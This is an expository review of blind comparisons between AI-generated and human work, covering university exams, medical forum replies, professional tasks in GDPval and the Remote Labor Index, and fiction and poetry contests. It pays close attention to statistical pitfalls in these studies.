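The 63 AI scripts made up about 5% of those marked. Markers flagged four of the AI scripts for any kind of misconduct or poor practice, so 94% went undetected. Markers mentioned AI in only two of the four flags.

| Module | Format | Student scripts | AI scripts | AI scripts flagged | Higher median grade |
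|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 | AI |
| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 | AI, by nearly a full degree class |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 | AI |
| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 | AI |
| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 | Students |

Across all modules, the AI scripts scored just over half a degree class (a class is ten marks) higher than the students' scripts. On their own module, 16% of student scripts scored above the median AI grade. These comparisons leave out the four flagged scripts.

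Scarfe and colleagues also drew random groups of student scripts, each as large as the AI group on that module, and compared the median marks. On four modules the AI group had the higher median nearly every time, but on the final-year module it did so only 19% of the time. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have struggled with the more abstract reasoning that final-year work requires, but warn against concluding much from three scripts. Essay length is unlikely to be the reason, because GPT-4 did well on the second-year essay.

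The 94% figure measures how often markers failed to flag AI scripts, not how well they could tell them from students' work. To flag a script, a marker had to be suspicious enough to report a student, and some may have had doubts they kept to themselves. The figure also has to be compared with how often markers flagged real students, because a department that never flags anything would miss 100% of AI scripts, however obvious they were.

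The markers were somewhat suspicious. ChatGPT was in the news every day, and the department had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true. Some had run exam questions through ChatGPT themselves to compare the results. But this level of suspicion was normal that summer, and GPT-4 still got good grades.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the students took the exams at home with internet access, and some of them probably used GPT-4 too. Scarfe and colleagues think such use was widespread. If so, part of the test compared GPT-4's answers with answers that students wrote using GPT-4, and those students might have corrected its mistakes or made its answers worse.

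### Newer models

Work written at home has since become even less useful as a human baseline. In a national survey cited in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), 88% of British undergraduates said they had used generative AI when preparing assessed work.

Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, avoided this problem by using supervised exams. They took the eight first-year mathematics exams at a British university and generated five answers to every question with the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT was using in March 2025. People copied the answers by hand into 40 exam scripts, which were mixed in with the real students' scripts. As far as the researchers know, the markers were unaware of the AI scripts when they began marking.

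The AI averaged 71.1 and the students 69.1, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.13). The gap varied widely between modules. The AI led by more than 22 marks in multivariable calculus, but students did better on three of the eight modules: groups and matrices (70.6 to 63.6), integration (66.8 to 53.8), and logic and linear algebra (74.0 to 61.4). In integration, the AI lost marks for relying on results that students normally meet in their third year. The researchers had not told it what the course covered. Mathematics exams provide little evidence about prose, but they show that students cheating at home does not fully explain the Reading result.

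Law exams require more writing. Professors at the University of Maryland gave their final exams to OpenAI's models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students' work. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), a version of GPT-4 earned grades from D to B+, and three semesters later a newer model, o3, earned three A+s and nothing below a B. The professors planned to make the grading truly blind the next time, so bias for or against the model may have affected the 2025 grades.

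In spring 2026 the professors tested GPT-5.5, which earned two A+s and no grade below a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). They saw no clear improvement over o3 and suggested that performance might have reached a plateau, though they acknowledged that eight exams are a small and noisy sample. The grading scale may also partly explain the result, because A+ is the highest grade and a model that already gets several has little room to show improvement.

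One way to make the test harder is to compare models with stronger writers. Salinas and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked 16 American law professors to write short answers to 40 questions like those students ask about contract law. The professors then judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and model answers. They preferred the model's answer to their colleagues' 75% of the time, and only the best professors did about as well as the models.

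## Answers to patients and professional documents

The law professors wrote their contract-law answers for a study and presumably tried to write good ones. An earlier comparison in medicine used replies that doctors had written for free to strangers on the internet.

### Replies on a medical forum

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly selected 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check the volunteers' credentials. The exchanges date from October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the doctors could not have used it. In December, the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

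Three judges from a panel of five health professionals compared the two replies to each question. They saw the replies in random order, without giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". They chose the better reply and rated each from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements.

| | Doctors | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality rating | 3.26 | 4.13 |
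| Mean empathy rating | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Replies of good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Replies of less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic replies | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| Mean length in words | 52 | 211 |

The main problem is the difference in length, shown in the last row. ChatGPT wrote four times as much, and about a quarter of the doctors' replies had 17 words or fewer. A doctor who answers strangers between other jobs has little reason to write at length, while ChatGPT doesn't get tired. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. In three sentences, the doctor said it sounded fine, advised flushing the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT expressed sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, and listed symptoms that would need urgent care. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's reply, though it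 left out Poison Control.

The judges' preferences also depended on more than the quality of the information. On a question about a head injury, they rated the doctor's information slightly higher (4.67 to 4.33), but they all preferred ChatGPT's reply, which they found much more empathetic. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have mistaken length for empathy.

The researchers answered the length objection by looking only at the doctors' longer replies. ChatGPT won 71.4% of judgements against replies above the median length, and 62.0% against the longest quarter. Its lead shrinks a lot but doesn't disappear. Even the longest quarter, though, were shorter on average than ChatGPT's replies, which averaged 211 words. The doctors averaged 52 words overall, so the longest quarter would have averaged only about 208 even if the rest had been blank, and the real figure must be lower.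 The doctors who wrote more may also have taken more care, so the comparison can't separate length from effort. It would have been easy to ask ChatGPT for 50-word replies, or to pay some doctors to spend ten minutes on each question.

The judges were also co-authors of the paper, and after a few pairs they could probably guess which reply was ChatGPT's from its length alone. A later study, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, avoids the first problem by repeating the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's replies higher for quality and empathy. Its researchers coded the content of the replies and found that the chatbot's offered more validation and encouragement and seemed less hurried. This supports the objection about hurried volunteers, but it also shows that the extra words did more than add length.

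Ayers and colleagues did not have the judges check accuracy separately, and accuracy matters more when the question is harder. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* studied drug queries that came mostly from doctors. Physicians' answers were much better than ChatGPT's, which were three to eight times as likely to contain factual errors. Newer models have done well on easier questions. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians. Assessors rated the physicians' replies worse in every area except the use of references, where the results were similar.

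Even in 2022, a worried person on Reddit would probably have got a better-written reply from ChatGPT than from a volunteer doctor. But that is little evidence of how well a doctor can write when paid for the time.

### Work that professionals were paid to do

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, uses much stronger comparison writers. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a legal brief, care plan, spreadsheet or set of slides. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

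The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Graders who work in the same occupation read the request and rank the unlabelled products. A typical comparison takes more than an hour, far longer than a crowd worker spends judging a short story. In the 2025 test, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the text unchanged, and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, while xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned itself by name. Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time. Chance would give at least 50%, and more if both graders usually picked the human, so 71% is decent agreement but far from a consensus. Other experts re-examined the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and thought its work was better in 23% of them.

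GPT-4o, a version of GPT-4 from spring 2024, came last of the seven models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports that GPT-4o won or tied against experienced professionals 12.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 and 47.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which came first.

Patwardhan and colleagues also used these scores to estimate how much time a professional would save by asking a model for a draft, checking it, and doing the whole task alone if the draft isn't good enough. Checking takes 109 minutes on average, and doing the task takes 404. GPT-4o's draft is good enough about one time in eight, which saves an average of 50 minutes of work, so the professional loses nearly an hour after checking. With GPT-5, the same routine saves about 45 minutes overall.

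Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

### What ties do to the score

The headline figure of 84.9% combines the tasks on which the model did better with those on which the grader saw no difference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* separates the two in an appendix. In the table below, the shares for ties and expert wins follow from the published figures by subtraction.

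| Model | Model better | Tie | Expert better | Model wins or ties | Score with no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat the experts in 71% of comparisons, a figure that includes ties. The experts won 29.1% of the comparisons and tied 21.1%, so they matched or beat the model in about 50%.

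When ties count as successes, two equally good professionals would each score above 50%. If graders called a tie 21.1% of the time, each professional would win half of the remaining comparisons, or 39.4% of the total, and have a "wins or ties" score of 60.6%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's 70.9% is therefore about ten points above equality, not twenty-one. Counting only clear wins has the opposite problem, because each of the two equal professionals would score 39.4% and appear worse than the other. The fairest single figure counts a tie as half a win. This gives GPT-5.2 Thinking 60.4%, close to the 61.0% that OpenAI reports with no ties.

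Ties made almost no difference to GPT-5's score in 2025, but they mattered more as models got closer to the experts. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking, it clearly won about 64% of comparisons. The experts clearly won only 15.1% whatever the tie rate, so the model's lead is large by any reasonable count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts GDPval by win rate, with wins plus ties as an option.

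### How much of this is writing?

GDPval's overall score covers many things besides prose. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that in the 2025 results, models did far worse on plain text than on other formats. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text, but 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides. GPT-5 had the highest plain-text win rate of the models, at 22%.

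The Decoder suggests that neat layout may have impressed the graders even when the content was no better, and that plain text removed this advantage. This is plausible because graders praised Claude's formatting in particular. But Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks differ in occupation and type, so they may have been harder for the models. A PDF can also contain pages of prose. Still, the plain-text result is a reason not to treat the 2025 overall score as a measure of writing.

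Formatting could also hurt a model's results. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting it to check its pages as images before submitting them eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

### Projects a client would accept

AI scored much lower on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published at almost the same time by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The index contains 240 freelance projects, most of which freelancers had sold through the online marketplace Upwork. The best AI agent, meaning a model that can use software to carry out a task, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

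The projects are longer than GDPval's tasks, with an average of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and most are not writing projects. Mazeika and colleagues included a lot of design, architecture, video and audio work because earlier tests had concentrated on software, research and writing, where models already did relatively well.

The grading is different too. Evaluators know which product is the freelancer's and use it as a reference. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's. A tie also counts as a success, but a product with one serious fault fails however good the rest is. Knowing the source could bias evaluators against the AI, although a video that won't play or a missing file would fail even without that bias.

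Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure is weak evidence of careful grading because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement.

By November 2026 the best score had risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the 41.3% for the company's own model, and the three other models with scores in its table got between 17.9% and 21.3%. Most of the improvement probably has little to do with prose.

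### Why the scores differ so much

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, while an older model had already matched or beaten professionals 85% of the time on GDPval. Both figures can be right because GDPval's graders only rank the products, whereas the Remote Labor Index also requires that a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

A model can do better than most competitors and still not be good enough for a particular client. Suppose a freelancer's report deserves 70 out of 100, a model's deserves 75, and an institute publishes nothing below 90. The model's report would win a blind comparison with the freelancer's, but the institute would reject both. Work can also lose a comparison and still be good enough. When experts looked again at the GPT-5 work that had lost on GDPval, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

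Longer jobs also score lower when every part has to be acceptable. If a model gets each part right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a four-part job 66% of the time and a twenty-part job only 12% of the time. Small improvements on each part then have a large effect. At 95% per part, the model completes the twenty-part job 36% of the time. This may explain some of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, and some of the rapid rise in scores on the latter.

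The tests also differ in how much the model has to work out. GDPval's requests supply the full context, including where to find things in the files. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had difficulty inferring the missing context. An employee often has to start from a vague request and decide what the report should be about. That decision affects the quality of the report, which can have excellent sentences and still bury its most important result. Bubeck's rewriting test could not have revealed that problem because the content was already settled.

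Because expert graders are slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained a model to grade GDPval work. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another, but it agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses.

A model with that bias can't be trusted to choose between its own draft and a person's to send to the client, so someone who can judge which is better still has to read both.

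## GPT-4 against amateur writers and against a prizewinning novelist

Two blind tests of GPT-4's fiction had opposite results. In 2023 it outscored five creative writing students at writing a comic story, and in 2024 it lost badly to the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. The tests used different human writers, judges and writing tasks, so both results could be right.

### A comic hero and a pterodactyl

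Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, wanted a prompt that no model could answer from memory. They asked for an epic account of single combat between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, in the style of John Kennedy Toole. Reilly, the hero of Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 1981, appears in no other novel and apparently in no fan fiction, so the models had little to copy.

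Twelve chatbots answered the prompt five times each, with no examples or further help. Five honours and postgraduate students of creative writing, amateurs with more training than most, wrote one story each after studying Toole's style. The researchers told them not to use a chatbot.

Ten students of the same kind, all experienced in marking fiction, scored the stories on ten items worth ten points each, five on general craft and five on this particular prompt. Each rater read 13 stories, one from each chatbot and one from a person, so each chatbot received ten ratings, as did the human writers as a group. The raters knew that some stories were by AI but not which ones. The acknowledgements mention only ten volunteers for the writing and grading combined, so the five writers were probably among the ten raters. If so, a writer could have marked their own story unless the researchers prevented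 it.

| Item | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 7.3 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Narrative elements | 7.8 | 8.7 | 0.9 |
| Spelling, grammar and structure | 7.3 | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| Plot logic | 7.2 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Creativity and originality | 8.0 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Toole's style | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Epic genre | 4.9 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Combat scene | 6.3 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| The two characters | 7.7 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
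| Dark humour | 6.4 | 6.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | 70.1 | 80.2 | 10.1 |

More than half of GPT-4's lead comes from two items, the epic genre and the combat scene. The prompt asked for both, so the students lost those points fairly, but a writer who cares most about sounding like Toole may not want to write a heroic battle. On the other eight items, GPT-4 led by 4.7 points out of 80. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which also ran on GPT-4, scored 69.5, slightly below the students.

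### Ten ratings or a hundred

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams compared total scores and found that GPT-4's ten-point lead was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 3 points in the students' favour to 23 points in GPT-4's. The students are therefore unlikely to have been much better, but the result does not show a tie, since it would fail an equivalence test with any sensible margin.

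They then ran a second test that treated every item score as a separate data point. This gave the students and GPT-4 100 scores each instead of ten, and GPT-4 came out significantly better (p = 0.00031). *The Unlikely Duel* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2024), a short summary of the study, calls this test "more fine-grained", but the raters had not read any more stories. The p-value fell because the second test assumes that the 100 scores are independent, so that a rater's score for a story's plot is unrelated to the same rater's score for its readability.

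That assumption is wrong if raters who enjoy a story give it higher marks on every item. In the extreme case, a rater gives a story the same mark on all ten items, so 100 scores hold no more information than ten. A researcher could then make any small difference significant just by adding items to the rubric.

The published figures show that the scores were far from independent. The variance of a total equals the sum of the items' variances if the items are independent, and is larger if they tend to rise and fall together. Independent items would give the students' totals a standard deviation of about 7.0 points, but the actual figure was 17.4. GPT-4's totals would have a standard deviation of about 4.3, but the actual figure was 7.3. The variance was therefore about six times what independent items would give for the students, and nearly three times for GPT-4. This makes the students' 100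 scores equivalent to about 16 independent ones, and GPT-4's to about 35.

There are effectively fewer than ten independent data points, because the ten ratings cover only five stories and two people who read the same story tend to agree about it (kappa was 0.48). With only five writers and one prompt, there is little basis for conclusions about creative writing students or fiction in general. Using more prompts would help, as in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), where each model wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. A mixed-effects model would also help. This is a statistical method that estimates separately how much scores vary between raters, texts and prompts, and it can use every item score without treating ten marks from one person as the opinions of ten people.

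Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams warn against taking their result as evidence of "superhuman storytelling". They draw the milder conclusion that the best chatbots' stories were not distinguishably worse than those of reasonably trained people, which fits the data even without the second test.

### Pron's titles and GPT-4's

Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024) wanted a contest like Garry Kasparov's chess matches against the computer Deep Blue, so in *Pron vs Prompt* they matched a top novelist, Pron, against GPT-4 Turbo, a later version than the one that wrote about the pterodactyl. The literary magazine *Granta* had named Pron one of the 22 best young writers in Spanish in 2010, and he had won the Alfaguara Prize for a novel in 2019.

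Pron and GPT-4 each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films. Each then wrote synopses of about 600 words for all 60 titles, their own and their opponent's. Pron wrote in Spanish, while GPT-4 wrote one set in Spanish and another in English.

Even the titles are very different. Pron's include "Mental illness three days a week" and "Pick a card, any card. No, not that one! Another!" GPT-4 proposed "Echoes of a lost dream", "Echoes of the future" and "The echo of silenced voices", as well as two titles with whispers and two with shadows. Any one of these could pass for a film title, but the repetition is obvious in a list of 30.

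Six judges scored the synopses from 0 to 3 on each quality without being told who had written them. Three taught literature or creative writing and compared the Spanish texts. The other three, who were translators or lecturers in translation, compared Pron's Spanish with GPT-4's English. The blinding was weak for the second group because every English text was by GPT-4, but on average they guessed who wrote each text no better than the first group did.

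For originality of style, Pron averaged 1.70 and GPT-4 averaged 0.63 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. For creativity, Pron averaged 1.94, about twice GPT-4's score in either language. On attractiveness, originality of plot, fitness for an anthology and having a recognizable voice, Pron also got mostly 2s and 3s and GPT-4 mostly 0s and 1s. Judges gave GPT-4 the top mark for creativity 11 times out of 360, though never twice for the same text.

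GPT-4's ratings were closer to Pron's in English than in Spanish. Different judges read each language, so Marco and colleagues compared the gap between Pron and GPT-4 within each group of judges. The gap was significantly smaller in English on five of seven qualities. The two exceptions were about theme, which depends least on language. The published p-values match tests on 60 averages, one per title, which is more cautious than counting all 180 judgements in each language separately.

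GPT-4 also wrote better from Pron's titles than from its own. Its scores rose by 57% for originality of style, 45% for fitness for an anthology and 30% for having its own voice. The 57% rise was from a low starting score. If the figure covers both languages equally, the score rose from about 0.39 to 0.60, still far below Pron's 1.70. The p-values for six qualities range from 0.01 to 0.15, while a standard correction for six comparisons would require a value below about 0.008, so the evidence for any one quality is weak, though all six moved in the same direction.

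One possible explanation is that judges saw the title above each synopsis, and a witty title may have put them in a better mood for the text. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Pron's synopses did slightly better under GPT-4's titles than under his own, by 9% for creativity. He told the researchers that he disliked GPT-4's titles and "tried to take them in completely different directions".

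In Pron's highest-rated synopsis, written for GPT-4's title "Fragments of an invisible yesterday", Walt Disney's feuding descendants bring him back to life. He wanders around his mansion, still thawing and leaving small puddles, until he has the idea for a theme park called Wokeland. In GPT-4's best synopsis in English, written for Pron's title "Don't tell mom", three siblings in a windswept town in Maine find an antique key under the floorboards and meet an old sea captain who speaks in riddles. Their mother has disappeared, so they agree to keep the secret from their father, which doesn't fit the title well.

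### Fourteen yes-or-no tests

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) broke creativity into 14 yes-or-no questions, so judges didn't have to decide what a 2 means on a 0-to-3 scale of originality. The questions were based on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a well-known set of psychological tests, and on what eight writers and teachers of writing said to look for in a short story. One question is whether the fictional world is believable to the senses, and another is whether the story has a subtext as well as a surface meaning. Judges also had to give a reason for every answer.

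The human texts were 12 short stories from *The New Yorker*, by authors such as Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarized each plot in one sentence, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from the summary. The models tended to write too little, so the researchers had them expand each story, up to 20 times, until it was within 200 words of the original's length.

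Ten other experts judged the stories. They were university teachers of creative writing, literary agents and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), a postgraduate degree for practising artists. Three of them read each group of four stories, without knowing who wrote them or how many were by AI. The table shows the pass rates for five of the tests and for all 14 together.

| Test | New Yorker | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | GPT-3.5 |
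|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative pacing | 94.4% | 52.8% | 61.1% | 8.3% |
| Originality in thought | 91.7% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 2.8% |
| Character development | 61.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Originality in form | 63.9% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Subtext | 88.9% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| All 14 tests | 84.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 8.7% |

The choice of unit matters much less here. The experts gave 2,016 yes-or-no answers, but these concern only 12 plots, so counting plots is more cautious. The experts also ranked the four stories in each group, and 32 of the 36 rankings (89%) put the New Yorker story first. Each plot had three judges and only four rankings put another story first, so at least ten of the 12 New Yorker stories were the favourite of most of their judges. If all four stories in every group were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen less than once in 25,000 tries.

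The experts agreed moderately on single tests (kappa averaged 0.41) and more closely on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69). Some of this agreement is probably because they all thought the New Yorker stories were much better.

This comparison was harder on the models than the one with Pron. The New Yorker writers chose their own ideas, and the magazine selected their stories from many others. The models had to work from one-sentence summaries of those ideas, and repeatedly lengthening a finished story is a poor way to get good pacing. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding stories by amateurs, but found them hard and expensive to collect and worried that crowd workers would use chatbots to write them. Such stories would have shown where GPT-4 stood between ordinary writers and famous ones. The experts attributed Claude's stories to an amateur more often than to an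 AI, but they attributed over 80% of GPT-4's to an AI.

### Writers, judges or task?

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams suggested two main reasons why their result differed from that of *Art or Artifice?*. The New Yorker writers were much stronger than the students in Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams's study, and had written freely while the models had to follow someone else's plot. The second reason largely doesn't apply to the contest with Pron, because he and GPT-4 wrote from the same titles, and GPT-4 still lost by a wide margin. The strength of the writers is therefore the better explanation.

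Differences in scoring also explain part of the disagreement. The pterodactyl rubric rewards correct spelling, tidy structure and following the prompt, and GPT-4 was good at all three. Marco and colleagues left grammar, coherence and fluency out of their rubric because models already did well on them. GPT-4 scored below the human writers on originality in all three tests. It was far behind the famous authors but only slightly behind the students, at 7.6 to their 8.0, a gap small enough that it may be due to chance.

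It is harder to tell how much the results depended on the judges. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalysed the ratings from these three tests and two others, using 17 measurable features of the texts to predict each reader's preferences. Readers fell into two groups. One, which included most general readers, gave more weight to features such as sentence length, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other, which included most experts, gave more weight to varied themes, rhythm and shifts of mood. The creative writing students from the pterodactyl test were split between the groups. Readers favoured AI texts in 22.95% of comparisons for the pterodactyl stories, 13.12% for Pron's contest and 2.16% for the New Yorker stories. GPT-4's lead is not visible in the first figure, because it covers all twelve chatbots and the weakest scored only 32 out of 100.

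We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the judges and how much from the writers, because both changed from one test to the next. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had experts and general readers judge writing from the same experiment. The experts preferred MFA writers to prompted models in 82.7% of cases, while the general readers preferred the AI. So changing the judges can be enough to reverse the result. But the pterodactyl raters were trained writers with marking experience, much closer to Pron's judges than general readers would be. The difference between losing to Pron and outscoring students is probably due mostly to the writers, then to the rubric and the prompt, and least to the judges. Measuring each share would take an experiment in which Pron and the students answer the same prompts and both panels read everything.

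### Repeats with newer models

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence has run an informal version of the test twice on his blog. In *AI writing results*, Lawrence (2023) reported that AI had written two of the three highest-rated pieces, though he later said the human authors had done better on the whole. For the second round, Lawrence (2025) posted eight pieces of about 350 words on the theme of a demon. Four were by professional fantasy authors, including Robin Hobb and himself, who had sold about 15 million books between them. ChatGPT 5 wrote the other four, according to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*.

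In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025), the AI's pieces this time had a higher average rating than the human authors' and included the overall favourite. Readers as a group identified the source correctly for three pieces and wrongly for three, and were evenly divided on the other two. Lawrence says that the test was not rigorous, that the human authors mostly write long series of novels, and that AI does best at very short lengths.

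Each of the eight pieces got at least 1,129 ratings, enough to show what Lawrence's readers thought of them. But only four were by AI and four by humans. Even if the AI pieces had taken the top four places, that would happen by chance one time in 70, and in fact a human piece came second.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked professional writers to judge passages of about 400 words phrase by phrase. A phrase counted as creative if it was fresh, made sense and suited its context. The odds that a phrase was creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for New Yorker fiction. One writer thought GPT-5's phrase "whisper that embarrassed the chairs" did not suit its context.

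Saakyan and colleagues used mixed-effects models, so they did not count every phrase as independent evidence. But four writers judged only five passages from each of the two models. The 95% interval for GPT-5's odds runs from 28% to 94% of the New Yorker's. OLMo, a much smaller open model, also had half the New Yorker's odds. Either the newer models had not improved in this respect, or they had improved in ways the measure does not capture.

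*CreativityPrism* (2025) reuses the 12 New Yorker plots to test other models, but a machine judges the stories, so the results don't show what experts would think of them. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), whether models or people rank higher depends on the measure. On EQ-Bench, a machine-scored rubric, the top models score between 81 and 84, and no group of human stories, including those from *The New Yorker*, scores above 78. The order reverses on a measure of how unpredictable a story remains near its end, where the New Yorker stories score 0.607 and the models 0.215. *Spoiler Alert* suggests that the rubric rewards fluent prose, complete structure and following instructions, qualities that also earned GPT-4 many of its points against the students.

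## Poems judged by general readers

Poetry should be an easy genre for a model, because a short poem gives readers less to judge than a story does and many people who read novels seldom read poems. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by ten well-known poets with poems by ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Readers liked ChatGPT's poems better. When asked whether a person or ChatGPT had written each poem, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

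The poets were Samuel Butler, Lord Byron, Geoffrey Chaucer, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Dorothea Lasky, Sylvia Plath, William Shakespeare and Walt Whitman. Only Lasky is still alive. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* that Porter and Machery took five poems by each from an online database, avoiding the most popular ones. They then asked ChatGPT for short poems in each poet's style and, according to Davis (2024) in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, kept the first five for each poet, whatever the quality. The readers were 1,634 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each read five poems by one named poet and five imitations, and said whether a person or AI had written each one.

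### Worse than a coin toss

Someone who guesses will be right about half the time, even if they guess "human" much more often than "AI". When half the poems are human,

accuracy = 1/2 + (H − A)/2,

where H is the share of human poems that readers call human and A is the share of AI poems that they call human. Guessers call both kinds human equally often, so the last term is zero. Accuracy falls below 50% only when readers call AI poems human more often than they do human poems. With more than 16,000 judgements, lucky or unlucky guessing is very unlikely to explain the result. The readers had noticed a difference between the two kinds of poem and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. If they had reversed every answer, they would have been right 53.4% of the time, so "indistinguishable" is not quite the right word.

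A misleading rule can push readers' accuracy below chance even if they use it only occasionally. Suppose that 80% of the AI poems and 40% of the human poems are easy to understand. A reader who calls every easy poem human and every other poem AI gets 20% of the AI poems and 40% of the human ones right, or 30% overall. If readers follow this rule for one poem in six and guess the rest, their accuracy is 46.7%.

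A different rule would have worked well. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found that ChatGPT nearly always wrote rhyming four-line stanzas in a regular metre, even when imitating Whitman. His rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It correctly classifies about 88% of the human poems and about 88% of ChatGPT's. Davis devised the rule after reading the poems, which inflates its accuracy on them, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 human poems in an anthology. A reader who took regular rhyme as a sign of a human poet would have been wrong about 88% of the time.

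Davis also noticed that one of the "AI" poems was really by Chaucer, because ChatGPT had reproduced lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Porter and Machery did not select among ChatGPT's poems, so a reader who recognized the lines and answered "human" was marked wrong. This was one poem in a hundred, so correcting it would raise accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### What the readers liked

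In a second experiment, 696 other Americans rated ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as rhythm, beauty and originality, on a scale from 1 to 7. Five poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and five were ChatGPT's imitations of the other five poets in the study. Porter and Machery randomly divided the readers into three groups. They told one group that each poem was by a named poet, told another that each was by an AI program, and told the third nothing about authorship. The first two groups were therefore misinformed about half the poems.

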